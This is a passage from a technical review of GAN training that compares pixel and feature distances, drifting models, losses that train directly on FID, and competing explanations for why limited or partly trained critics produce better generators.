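The closest test on plain pixels uses the Sinkhorn divergence, which also subtracts half of each distribution's smoothed distance to itself. Under very heavy smoothing, the transport plan pairs every sample equally with every other, and the divergence becomes half the energy distance. Under very light smoothing, the correction disappears if each self-distance compares a batch with itself, because the optimal plan matches every sample to itself at zero distance and leaves nothing to subtract. The blurry faces that Stanczuk and colleagues obtained at smoothing levels of 0.01 and 1 are therefore weak evidence for or against the correction. W-Flow avoids the problem by using a separate batch for the self-distance, so that no sample can be matched to itself.

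When Stanczuk and colleagues repeated their 20-dimensional simulation with heavier smoothing, using the Sinkhorn divergence at $\epsilon = 100$, the value was already close to zero with 500 samples, so the sampling problem had nearly gone. Typical distances are about 6 in that simulation and almost 70 between faces, so the equivalent smoothing for faces is around 1,000. They trained the entropic critic on CelebA at that level, and the generated faces were still blurry and resembled cluster centres.

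One possible reason is noise. The energy distance gives gradients that are right on average, but any single one can be far off. In the coin example, the true gradient $4(q-p)$ shrinks as the model improves, while the noise from the batch does not. Bellemare and colleagues list analyzing and reducing this variance among their open questions. Measuring distance between pixels is a separate cause of blur. The energy distance guarantees only that a perfect generator has the best score, and generators in practice are imperfect. When computed on pixels, it can still rank a smooth average above a sharp face whose features are slightly out of place.

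## What changes when the distance compares features instead of pixels

Most of the experiments so far used the Euclidean distance between pixels as the ground metric. Stanczuk and colleagues argue that this metric would lead to poor images even with an optimal critic and no error from small samples. The best pairing of real and generated images still gives an average of pixel distances, so any fault in the pixel distance carries over to that average.

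Stanczuk and colleagues show the fault in pixel distance with photographs from ImageNet. Each example has an original, a slightly altered copy that a person would consider almost the same, and an unrelated photograph that is closer to the original in pixel distance than the copy is. Two photographs of one person under different lighting can also be far apart. The examples were chosen because they are absurd, so they prove that such reversals happen but not how often.

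A strip of six pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1) shows how pixel distance can reverse a viewer's ranking. Shifting the pattern by one pixel flips every pixel, so the shifted strip is $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ from the original. A plain grey strip, with every pixel at 0.5, is only half as far away, at 1.22, although a viewer would see the right pattern in the shifted strip and no pattern in the grey one.

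### Which errors the metric favours

Even with a poor ground metric, the best generator is one that reproduces the data distribution exactly. Its distributional distance is zero under the pixel metric and under any other metric that is zero only for identical images. The metric matters while the generator is imperfect, because it determines which errors add least to the distance. For example, a generator that can't place stripes precisely reduces the pixel distance by painting grey instead.

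The same preference would affect an optimal critic network, because the Lipschitz constraint limits the critic's slope per unit of pixel distance.

Stanczuk and colleagues present their claim as a conjecture, and their training runs don't test it in isolation. Their Sinkhorn runs produced blurry images at every smoothing level, but all of them compared pixels with the Euclidean distance. A direct test has to change the ground metric and keep the rest of the training the same.

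Pinetz and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on MNIST. They used the Sinkhorn algorithm, with batches of 1,000, to train a generator with one hidden layer that turned two random numbers into a digit. They compared four ways of measuring the distance between images: the Euclidean distance, the $\ell_1$ distance (the sum of absolute pixel differences), the cosine distance, which ignores overall brightness, and SSIM, a similarity index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

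| Cost | Generated digits |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | Digits everywhere, but blurry transitions between them |
| $\ell_1$ | Sharper images and transitions, but some images show no digit |
| Cosine | Blurrier than Euclidean, with some digits missing |
| SSIM | Realistic digits, but several missing, including 4 and 6 |

A small example explains the difference between the first two costs. Suppose the data consist of three strips of three pixels, each with a different pixel lit, and the generator has to cover all three with one image. Under the $\ell_1$ distance, the best image is sharp but empty, with all three pixels black. Its average distance to the strips is 1, compared with 1.33 for a copy of one strip. Under the Euclidean distance, the best image is a blur with all three pixels at one third brightness. Its average distance is 0.82, compared with 0.94 for a copy.

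Pinetz and colleagues judged the digits by eye and used a very small network, so the test is weak evidence about which cost is best for photographs. It does show that changing the ground metric changes the kind of error. No cost in the test gave both sharp images and a complete set of digits.

### How a feature distance changes the gradient

The alternative is to pass both images through a network $\phi$ and compare the outputs, called features. If the network responds to edges, textures and objects, a slightly shifted photograph can stay close to the original. The cost of matching a generated image $y$ to a real image $x$ becomes $\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|$, and its gradient is

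$$\nabla_y \|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\| = J_\phi(y)^{\top}\, \frac{\phi(y)-\phi(x)}{\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|},$$

where the matrix $J_\phi(y)$ describes how the features respond to small changes in the pixels. With a pixel cost, the generated image moves in a straight line towards its real partner. With a feature cost, the direction passes back through the network, so what the network has learned about images reaches the generator, as it does with an ordinary critic.

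But a feature distance of zero means only that the features match. If the features don't depend on some property of the images, the generator can get that property wrong without increasing the distance. The pixel distance is affected by every property of the images, although it ranks errors badly.

Early work trained the feature network as an adversary to the generator. Pinetz and colleagues took this set-up from Aude Genevay and others for their CIFAR-10 comparison. The training objective must keep the adversary from pushing all features apart. Pinetz and colleagues explain that the Sinkhorn divergence does this through its self-distance terms, which encourage the network to give similar features to images from the same distribution.

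Genevay's group also tried the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based measure of how much two distributions differ. It gave an Inception Score of 4.04, almost the same as the Sinkhorn divergence, so choosing between transport and a kernel made little difference. Both methods scored well below the neural critics, so learned features alone were not enough to match them with batches of 200 images.

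### Drifting models with and without features

Much stronger evidence comes from drifting models, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*. These generators produce an image in a single pass. During training, each generated sample $x$ gets a direction of movement

$$V(x) = \frac{\sum_j k(x,y_j)(y_j-x)}{\sum_j k(x,y_j)} - \frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)(x_i-x)}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}, \qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|/\tau},$$

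where the $y_j$ are real samples, the $x_i$ are other generated samples, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight $k$ falls with distance. The first term pulls the sample towards nearby real ones, and the second pushes it away from nearby generated ones. W-Flow uses a similar difference of averages but takes its weights from transport plans. A drifting model doesn't minimise a Wasserstein distance, but it depends just as much on how it measures the distance between two images.

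Deng and colleagues tested this dependence using ImageNet. Their generator produced latents, compressed codes of 4,096 numbers that a decoder turns into images. When they trained it with an older kernel method that compared the latents directly, the FID was 214.6, so the images were unusable. Computing the same kind of movement from the features of a pretrained image encoder reduced the FID to 18.61, with the same data and numbers of real and generated samples. Further refinements reduced it to 8.46.

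Better encoders lowered the FID. For a generator that produced latents, a wider encoder with longer pretraining and some training on class labels lowered it from 8.46 to 3.36. When the generator produced pixels instead, the same changes to the encoder lowered the FID from 32.11 to 9.35, and adding a second pretrained encoder lowered it to 3.70. Deng and colleagues could not get their method to work on ImageNet without an encoder.

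These results fit Stanczuk and colleagues' conjecture, but noise is another possible explanation. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure without an encoder to noise in the estimated direction, which becomes much less reliable as the number of dimensions grows. In their account, the encoder helps by mapping images into a space where a batch of practical size is enough. They also suggest that good features keep similar images close together, so some kernel weights are large enough to be informative. The ablation changes both the noise and how similarity is measured, so it can't separate the two effects.

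Batch size still mattered in feature space. Every run used 64 generated images per class, and the FID fell from 20.43 with one real image per class to 8.46 with 64 real images. Deng and colleagues expect larger samples to make the estimated direction more accurate, so with suitable features, a better estimate did go with better images.

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models*, provide a closer comparison with pixels. They train the encoder alongside the generator, starting from

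$$E(x) = x + R(x),$$

where the network $R$ initially outputs zero. At the start, the features are therefore the pixels themselves, and they always contain as many numbers as the image. Before each generator step, the encoder learns to make real and generated images easier to tell apart by their distances to the rest of the batch. Across several datasets, this lowered the FID by about 82% to 95% compared with drifting on pixels, without any pretrained encoder.

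The improvement may come from concentrating the relevant differences in fewer directions, which would also make small batches more informative. It can't come simply from shorter feature vectors, because the number of coordinates stayed the same. Alternatively, the encoder may help by adapting to the generator's current errors, as a discriminator does. But adaptation can't fully explain the benefit of features, because Deng and colleagues used fixed encoders. *Teacher-Feature Drifting* (2026) also takes its features from a fixed source, the hidden layers of the pretrained diffusion model that the one-step generator learns to imitate.

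Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a generator could differ from the data in ways their fixed encoder misses. They therefore combine features from many layers and positions, and add a term that compares the raw latents. If that term reaches zero only when the two distributions match, the generator can't satisfy the whole objective by matching features alone. They prove that the term has this property with a Gaussian kernel, but for the kernel they use, they prove it only when both distributions are normal.

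### Training directly on FID

FID is itself a distance between features, and its formula is differentiable, so a generator can in principle train on it. The obstacle is sample size. FID compares covariance matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 entries, which a batch of about a thousand images can't estimate reliably. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by keeping a running average of the feature statistics. For the mean of the generated features, the update is

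$$m_g \leftarrow \beta\, m_g + (1-\beta)\, m_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \beta = 0.999,$$

and the covariance comes from a similar average. The value of the loss therefore reflects many thousands of recent images, while the gradient passes only through the current batch of 1,024.

A one-step ImageNet generator had an FID of 3.31 after ordinary training. Further training with this loss raised the FID to 3.84 when the statistics came from the current batch alone, but lowered it to 0.81 when they came from the running average. The more accurate estimate of the training objective again gave a better result, at least by the measure the generator was trained on.

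The 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 against the training set, so by this measure the generator's images were better than real ones. To check this, Yang and colleagues computed the same Fréchet distance using features from five other image encoders and divided each result by the distance for the validation photographs. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as real photographs are.

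The table compares generators trained on different features. DINOv2 and MAE are encoders trained without labels, while SigLIP and CLIP were trained to match images with text. No generator in the table was trained on CLIP features, so the CLIP ratio is an independent check.

| Features in the loss | FID | CLIP ratio | Average ratio over six encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
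| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features cut the FID by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled the FID and more than halved the CLIP ratio. The CLIP ratio favors SigLIP because both SigLIP and CLIP learned from images and text. But MAE learned without text, and training on its features also gave a much lower CLIP ratio than training on Inception features. Yang and colleagues judged that the generators trained on newer encoders drew objects with better structure than the generator with the lowest FID.

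### Whether people prefer the images with better scores

Yang and colleagues also asked 17 people to compare grids of nine images and collected 2,929 votes on which grid looked more faithful. In all three families of generators, people preferred the versions trained on the combination of SigLIP, Inception and MAE to the original generators. Those versions scored better on both FID and the average ratio, so the votes don't show which metric better matches human judgment.

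The comparison with real photographs is more informative. People preferred the photographs even to the generator that did best against them, although its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs. The ratio averaged over six encoders was 1.89 for this generator and 1 for real images, so it ranked the two as people did, whereas FID did not. The voters judged only how good the images looked, while FID also depends on variety. They also did not compare the generator trained on Inception alone with the others, so the claim that the lowest FID did not give the best images rests on the researchers' own judgement.

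### How a generator can exploit FID

FID can miss differences between real and generated images for two reasons. It compares only the features that the Inception network extracts, and it reduces those features to a mean and a covariance. For example, suppose a feature is always either $-1$ or $1$ in real images, with equal probability. A generator that produces a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for that feature matches it perfectly under FID, even though most of the generated values never occur in the data.

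Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *AdvFD* that the first kind of blind spot is large enough to see. They froze a generator and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower the FID when added to its images. The pattern they found reduced the FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it left clearly visible artefacts.

The same thing can happen in ordinary training on the loss that Yang and colleagues proposed. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of one run on Inception features, the Fréchet distance in those features fell by 29.4%, while the distance in CLIP features rose by 8.5%. The measures diverged even more when Yang and colleagues converted a generator that normally takes 50 steps into a one-step generator. Training on Inception features lowered the FID from 3.71 to 0.76, but the average ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48.

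A stress test optimised the Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The resulting generator had an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and its average ratio was 50.66.

FID is still useful for comparing critics despite these failures. The generators in the comparison by Pinetz and colleagues had FIDs of about 40 and did not train on Inception features, so they had much less opportunity to exploit the score. The risk is greater for recent one-step generators. The best drifting model has an FID of 1.54, below that of real photographs, and its encoder was partly trained on ImageNet class labels, as Inception was. When Deng and colleagues left out the label training, the FID rose only to 1.72.

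### Features that adapt to the generator

Gao and colleagues attribute the exploitation to the features staying fixed, which gives the generator time to learn to exploit their blind spots. To prevent this, they add a second set of features, from a network trained to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images while the generator is trained to reduce it. This restores the adversarial training that optimizing FID directly had removed, but the second network outputs features instead of a critic's single score. It learns the space in which a fixed distance formula is applied, whereas the critic in a Wasserstein GAN learns scores under a fixed ground metric.

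This adversary needs a constraint for the same reason a critic does. If it multiplies all its features by $c$, the Fréchet distance grows by a factor of $c^2$, even though the images are no more different than before. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that real images' features always have the same spread in every direction. Training became unstable without the rescaling, and the FID rose to 10.69. With the rescaling, the FID of their smallest converted generator improved from 1.00 to 0.79, and the average ratio over three encoders not used in training improved from 8.45 to 6.03. For a larger generator, that ratio fell from 5.46 to 3.20.

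The adversary in these runs started as a copy of the Inception network, whose fixed features had been easy to exploit. All three of Gao and colleagues' measures became worse when they added this copy but kept it frozen, and improved when they let it train against the generator.

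## Why a critic short of the optimum can teach better

With the original GAN loss, a perfect discriminator gives the generator no gradient, which is a good reason to keep the discriminator imperfect. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou designed the Wasserstein critic to avoid this problem. Researchers have since proposed other explanations for why a limited or partly trained critic might still produce a better generator, but they disagree about how the limitation helps.

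### Zero gradient from a perfect discriminator

In the original game, generator training lowers the average of $\log(1-D(x))$ over generated samples $x$. The gradient of this loss at one sample is

$$\nabla_x \log(1-D(x)) = -\frac{\nabla D(x)}{1-D(x)}.$$

If the real and generated samples occupy separate regions, a perfect discriminator outputs 1 on every real sample and 0 on every generated one. Since a probability can't go below 0, the discriminator is at a minimum at every generated sample. If it is smooth there, each generated sample receives a gradient of zero.

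The regions don't have to be completely separate. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou proved the same result for samples on two low-dimensional surfaces that merely cross, like two curves in a plane. The crossing contains no probability mass, so errors there cost the discriminator nothing. They also covered discriminators that are only nearly perfect. If the errors in value and slope together stay below $\epsilon$, the generator's gradient is shorter than

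$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the generated samples respond to the generator's weights. An error of 0.01 therefore leaves a gradient of about $M/100$ at most.

To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached full accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples looked very good. After 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

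Goodfellow and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and recommended that the generator maximise $\log D(x)$ instead. This is called the non-saturating loss. Write the discriminator as $D = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, where $h$ is the raw score before the network converts it to a probability. The gradients of the two losses are then

$$\nabla_x \log(1-D) = -D\,\nabla h, \qquad \nabla_x(-\log D) = -(1-D)\,\nabla h.$$

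If the discriminator gives a generated sample a 0.001 probability of being real, the original loss passes a thousandth of the slope of $h$ to the generator, while the non-saturating loss passes almost all of it.

The slope of $h$ must still point in a direction that improves the samples. Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their experiment with the non-saturating loss. For every generator except the one that had already converged, the gradients grew rapidly and became noisier as the discriminator trained, and updates that used them made the samples noticeably worse. They explain the noise with a model in which the discriminator's value and slope have independent random errors, which makes the update a ratio of two noise terms with no finite average. They concede that full independence is too strong an assumption.

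The Wasserstein critic avoids the flat region because its scores have no lower bound. In the example with real points at 0 and 1 and generated points at 2 and 3, a discriminator's output can drop from 1 to 0 between positions 1 and 2 and stay flat afterwards. The critic's score can fall by at most one unit per unit of distance, and it keeps falling through 2 and 3 because lower scores for generated samples increase the difference the critic maximises. Its slope at the generated points therefore stays as steep as the limit allows, however long it trains.

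This removes the old objection to an optimal critic, but the critic's scores still don't measure realism. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) shows an optimal Wasserstein critic whose highest values lie away from the real data. The same happens on the line, where the optimal critic $f(x)=-x$ gives a sample at $x=-5$ a higher score than either real point. The slope is useful at $x=2$ and $x=3$, but a generator that kept following it against a frozen critic would move its samples past the real data.

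### Distances that the critic network defines

Another view starts from the fact that a critic network can represent only some functions. On this view, the network computes a distance of its own, and its failure to match the Wasserstein-1 distance is no defect. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, defined this as the neural net distance,

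$$d_{\mathcal F}(P_r,P_g) = \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\,\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_r}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_g}[f(y)]\,\right|,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions that one network can represent as its weights vary. If $\mathcal F$ contained every 1-Lipschitz function, this would be the Wasserstein-1 distance.

The restriction makes the distance much easier to estimate from samples. For the Wasserstein-1 distance, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Arora and colleagues proved that for a critic network with $p$ weights, by contrast, the neural net distance between two sample sets is within $\epsilon$ of its value for the full distributions, with high probability, once each set contains

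$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples. Here $c$ is a constant and $L$ measures how quickly the network's output changes with its weights. The number of dimensions does not appear. The proof works because a network of limited size can represent only so many meaningfully different functions, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate the average of all of them at once.

The bound is less useful for networks of realistic size. With a million weights and an error of 0.1, $p/\epsilon^2$ is 100 million before including the constant and the logarithm, while CelebA has about 200,000 images. The theorem explains why restricting the critic helps in principle, but it does not guarantee that any particular GAN critic generalises.

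Limiting the critic's size also has a drawback, which Arora and colleagues derive from the same bound. If $m$ samples are enough to estimate the neural net distance, a generator that outputs only those $m$ images is within $\epsilon$ of the real distribution by that distance. No critic of this size can reliably detect that all the other images are missing, even if it trains on far more real data.

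Restricting the critic to linear functions makes the distance easier to estimate but can hide differences between the generator and the data. If the slope is at most 1, the distance is the gap between the two means, which can be estimated well from a modest sample in any number of dimensions. But in the example with data at the four corners of a square, a generator that always outputs the centre has the same mean as the data, so this distance is zero, although the Wasserstein-1 distance is 1.41.

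### Evidence that small critics lose diversity

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for this loss of diversity in trained GANs. They used the birthday paradox, which implies that if a generator draws evenly from $N$ distinct images, a sample of about $\sqrt N$ is likely to contain a repeat. They generated a batch of images, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and checked them by eye for near-duplicates.

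With a DCGAN trained on CelebA, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests roughly $400^2 = 160{,}000$ distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. The duplicates were not copies of training images, so the generator had lost variety without memorising the data. With a stacked GAN trained on CIFAR-10, duplicates appeared in batches of 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars. The test doesn't distinguish a small collection of images from a large one in which a few images are far too common, though either would be a failure.

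Arora and Zhang then varied the width of the discriminator while keeping the other settings fixed. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, so the smaller discriminators did worse. They call the experiment crude, but it directly tests the effect of limiting the critic. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, notes that a stronger discriminator detects missing modes better but is harder to optimise and needs more samples.

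The theory of neural net distances therefore supports limiting the critic's size, but not undertraining it. A neural net distance is defined as a maximum over the critics the network can represent, so a critic that stops training early underestimates that distance, just as it may underestimate the Wasserstein-1 distance.

### A distance suited to the task

*Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling* (Huang, Berard and colleagues, 2017) argued that the restriction can be an advantage. Training aims to produce realistic and varied images, and no standard formula measures that. A network's architecture influences which differences between images it can detect. A convolutional critic may hardly react when a shape shifts or bends slightly, yet still detect blur. The paper therefore regards the distance defined by a critic network as a better objective than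 the exact Wasserstein distance it was supposed to approximate.

Huang and colleagues support this with a result from structured prediction, where a program predicts a label made of many parts. A label with $T$ yes-or-no parts has $2^T$ possible values. Learning with a loss that only records whether the whole label is right can take a number of examples proportional to $2^T$ in the worst case. Counting the wrong parts instead can reduce this to a number proportional to $T$, under certain conditions. For 20 parts, the factor falls from about a million to 20. The analogy suggests that a more forgiving loss can be much easier to learn from, but they acknowledge that extending the result to generators is not straightforward.

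The experiments are consistent with the argument but don't test it separately from other explanations. A generator trained on the exact Wasserstein distance between batches produced decent but blurry digits on MNIST and no meaningful images on CIFAR-10. A linear critic could not distinguish MNIST digits with added noise from clean ones, but convolutional critics could.

They also compared a Wasserstein GAN using the gradient penalty with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator trained to assign high likelihood to the data. On 1,585 handwritten eights at 512 by 512 pixels, the GAN produced sharp strokes and the VAE produced grey, averaged ones. In another test, each training image showed five digits that added to 25. The GAN's sums clustered more tightly around 25 than the VAE's, and it produced more of the digit combinations that the researchers had withheld from training. However, a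 VAE doesn't minimise the exact Wasserstein distance, so these comparisons can't show whether a network critic is better than an exact one.

### The gradient penalty and congested transport

The gradient penalty changes the critic's problem in a way that mathematicians can describe exactly. Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, studied the one-sided version, which punishes only slopes above 1. They proved that its maximum equals the lowest cost of moving the real distribution onto the generated one when crowded routes cost extra. In terms of the usual penalty weight $\lambda$, that cost is

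$$\min \int \left[\,i(x) + \frac{i(x)^2}{4\lambda\,\sigma(x)}\,\right]dx,$$

where the minimum is over all ways of routing the mass. The traffic intensity $i(x)$ measures how much mass travels through the point $x$. The density $\sigma(x)$ describes how often the penalty samples that point, given that it picks random points on lines between real and generated samples.

The first term adds up the distance all the mass travels, so on its own it would give the Wasserstein-1 distance. The second term penalizes congestion. It grows with the square of the traffic and is lower where $\sigma$ is high, so Milne and Nachman compare $\sigma$ to a local speed limit.

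A short calculation shows why the result must exceed the Wasserstein-1 distance $W$. Take the critic that is optimal under the strict Lipschitz constraint and multiply its scores by $g > 1$. The difference of mean scores rises to $gW$, while the penalty is at most $\lambda(g-1)^2$. The best choice is

$$g = 1 + \frac{W}{2\lambda},$$

which brings the objective to $W + W^2/(4\lambda)$. The penalised critic therefore always gains by being too steep, and it gains more when the distributions are far apart. At a distance of 50, with the usual $\lambda = 10$, the slope is 3.5 when it should be 1. For the four image pairs in the benchmark by Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, the formula with $\lambda = 10$ gives overestimates by factors of 1.9 to 3.9, close to the measured factors of 1.9 to 3.6. So the large errors of that critic probably come from the penalty itself, and longer training would not remove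 them.

Milne and Nachman also derived the slope of the exact solution. Wherever there is traffic,

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(1 + \frac{i(x)}{2\lambda\,\sigma(x)}\right)e(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the direction of length 1 that leads along the traffic towards the real data. An optimal Wasserstein critic gives a generated sample only this direction. The penalised critic's gradient is also longer where more mass has to pass. Common optimisers largely cancel a change in the overall size of the gradient, but they don't cancel differences between the samples in a batch, so this extra information can affect the generator.

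Milne and Nachman offer two intuitions for how this could improve training. Samples that have far to move may get steeper gradients, which could explain why training is faster with the penalty than with weight clipping. Sending all the mass to one point also causes congestion, so the penalty might make blurry averages score worse. The average face would then no longer score better than real faces on small batches.

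The second suggestion looks doubtful, because the penalty samples points from the same lines along which mass would travel to the average. Where a lot of mass travels, $\sigma$ is also high, so the amount the penalty adds to the distance stays moderate. More precisely, the difference between a critic's scores for two samples can't exceed its slope added up along the line between them, so a pair at distance $r$ can contribute at most $r + r^2/(4\lambda)$ to the objective.

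In the CelebA comparison by Stanczuk and colleagues, the average face was closer to a batch of real faces (47.91) than a second batch of real faces was (50.67). With $\lambda = 10$, the penalised objective is at most about 105 for the average face, plus a small term for the variation in individual distances, and at least 115 for the second real batch. The average face would therefore still have the lower objective unless those distances had a standard deviation of nearly 20. If the penalised critic doesn't favour this blurry average, the likely reason is that it never reaches the optimum for a single batch.

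The theorem also assumes a critic that can represent any function and is trained to completion. Milne and Nachman leave open what further effects limited networks, finite samples and unfinished training have.

### Learning where the divergence has no slope

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, questioned whether the distance a perfect critic would compute explains training. They turned the parallel-segments example from *Wasserstein GAN* into an experiment. The real data lay on a random straight line in a high-dimensional space, and the generator had to learn its position and direction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two lines that don't coincide is constant, so gradient descent on that divergence could not make progress.

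A GAN with the non-saturating loss learned the line anyway. Fedus and colleagues trained it for 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator updates before each, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each setting. The fit was weaker in higher dimensions, but one success is enough to show that this kind of GAN can do the task. The divergence describes the loss after the discriminator has fully adapted to the current generator. A discriminator that has had only five updates since the last generator step can still have a slope that leads towards the data.

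Too many discriminator updates made results worse in some experiments, and too few did in others. With the non-saturating loss, 1, 5 or 10 updates per generator step worked better than 100. Adding a gradient penalty reduced the harm from extra updates, although they did not always improve the fit. But when Fedus and colleagues cut the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty from five updates to one, the images became worse on all three of their datasets.

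The loss at 100 updates matches what Arjovsky and Bottou predicted for a nearly perfect discriminator. The decline from five updates to one shows that undertraining the critic does not help by itself. Bellemare and colleagues also expect a critic trained to convergence to overfit, which could be another reason long training hurts on real images. Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the synthetic lines, because those data have a very simple structure.

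### Simultaneous training as a restraint

Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, argue that any explanation based on an optimal critic runs into a problem whether or not the critic is restricted. An unrestricted critic can always distinguish generated images from real ones by flaws that nobody can see, for example by giving high scores to the exact training images and low scores to everything else, so it assigns the same maximal loss to good and bad generators. Restricting the critic's slope prevents this but requires a measure of how similar two images are, and pixel distance is a poor one.

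Their alternative is that the restraint comes from training both networks at the same time. They illustrate it with a game between two numbers, in which $x$ tries to lower and $y$ tries to raise

$$x^2 + 10xy + y^2.$$

If $x$ stays fixed, $y$ can increase the value without limit by growing. If both move at once, with a step size of 0.09 for $x$ and 0.01 for $y$, they spiral in to $(0,0)$, and their distance from it shrinks by about 4% per step on average. When $y$ grows, $x$ moves quickly to the opposite sign, which makes the term $10xy$ negative, so moving $y$ back toward 0 increases the value. With equal step sizes of 0.03, the distance grows by about 4% per step, and when $y$ learns nine times as fast as $x$, it grows by about 12%. The point $(0,0)$ is stable only if $y$, the player in the critic's role, learns slowly enough.

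Schäfer and colleagues call this effect implicit competitive regularisation. To look for it in practice, they trained a GAN on MNIST for 9,000 steps, until it produced good digits, and then continued in two ways. When they froze the generator and trained only the discriminator, its loss soon fell almost to zero, but when they trained both networks, the loss stayed roughly stable and the discriminator changed much more slowly. The overtrained discriminator was also fragile, since training the generator against it for a few steps raised its loss sharply.

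This shows that simultaneous training holds the discriminator back, but not that it favours good images. To argue that it does, Schäfer and colleagues hypothesise that a discriminator learns visible flaws faster than invisible ones. If so, it learns slowly against a generator whose remaining flaws are hard to see, and slow learning by the discriminator makes a point stable. They tested the hypothesis on CIFAR-10 by stopping generators at different stages of training and training a new discriminator against each. All the discriminators eventually became nearly perfect, but they improved more slowly against generators with higher Inception Scores. Since the generators differed mainly in how long they had trained, this is a correlation within one kind of model.

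A toy model shows how the mechanism could work. A small generator had to match the pair of numbers $(2,2)$, which it could not reach exactly, and the researchers divided the second number by 100 before passing it to the discriminator. In 13 of 20 runs, the generator spent long periods matching the first number, which the discriminator learned faster, while leaving errors in the second. The generator favoured the more noticeable feature even though it had no formula for how noticeable each one was.

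Finally, they strengthened the effect with competitive gradient descent, which chooses each network's step by accounting for the other's simultaneous step. In the toy model, the behaviour then appeared in 17 of 20 runs. On CIFAR-10, the method worked best with the Wasserstein loss and no clipping, penalty or other restriction on the critic. Its Inception Score was about 10% higher than that of the gradient penalty with Adam, a standard optimiser, and its FID was also better. The best generator in the study was therefore trained with a critic that did not estimate a distance, because an unrestricted critic's difference of scores has no upper limit.

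The comparison changed both the optimiser and the penalty, so it doesn't prove that the stronger competitive effect caused the gain. Competitive gradient descent also needed considerably more computation than spectral normalisation with Adam. But the result does show that good images don't require an explicit limit on the critic's slope.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

These explanations are partly compatible, because the same critic can have a limited architecture and a penalty that changes its objective, and the generator can update before that critic finishes learning. But the explanations lead to different predictions about a critic that is trained to its own optimum before every generator step.

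| Explanation | Effect of a fully trained critic | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat discriminator | Harmful only if nothing limits the slope | Equal harm under a strict slope limit |
| Distance defined by the network | Helpful, given enough data | Worse images despite unlimited data |
| Congested transport | Helpful | No loss when every sample's gradient has length 1 |
| Competitive regularisation | Harmful, because hidden flaws take over | Images that keep improving as the critic trains longer |

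The flat-discriminator explanation has the strongest support, from a proof and from direct measurements, but it applies to the original GAN loss and can't explain why an accurate Wasserstein critic would do harm. The evidence on network size is cruder, and it favours larger critics for diversity. Congested transport explains very well why the penalised critic gets the distance wrong, but its link to image quality is still a conjecture. Fedus and colleagues also found no clear winner between penalties that sample different points, which suggests that the choice of congestion cost matters little. Competitive regularisation is the only explanation that implies an unfinished critic is better in itself. It depends on the assumption that what a network learns quickly is what people notice, and the main evidence for that is the correlation on CIFAR-10.

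The existing runs don't distinguish between the last three explanations, because extra critic updates on a fixed dataset also increase overfitting. Researchers could remove that problem by using an already trained generator to supply unlimited "real" images. They could then keep the critic network and the penalty fixed and vary only the number of critic updates, from one to several thousand per generator step. If the images kept improving with more updates, the distance the critic defines would be a good objective, and stopping its training early would only save computation. If the images improved and then got worse, even with fresh data and a bound on the critic's slope, the better explanation would be the restraint that comes from training the critic and generator simultaneously.

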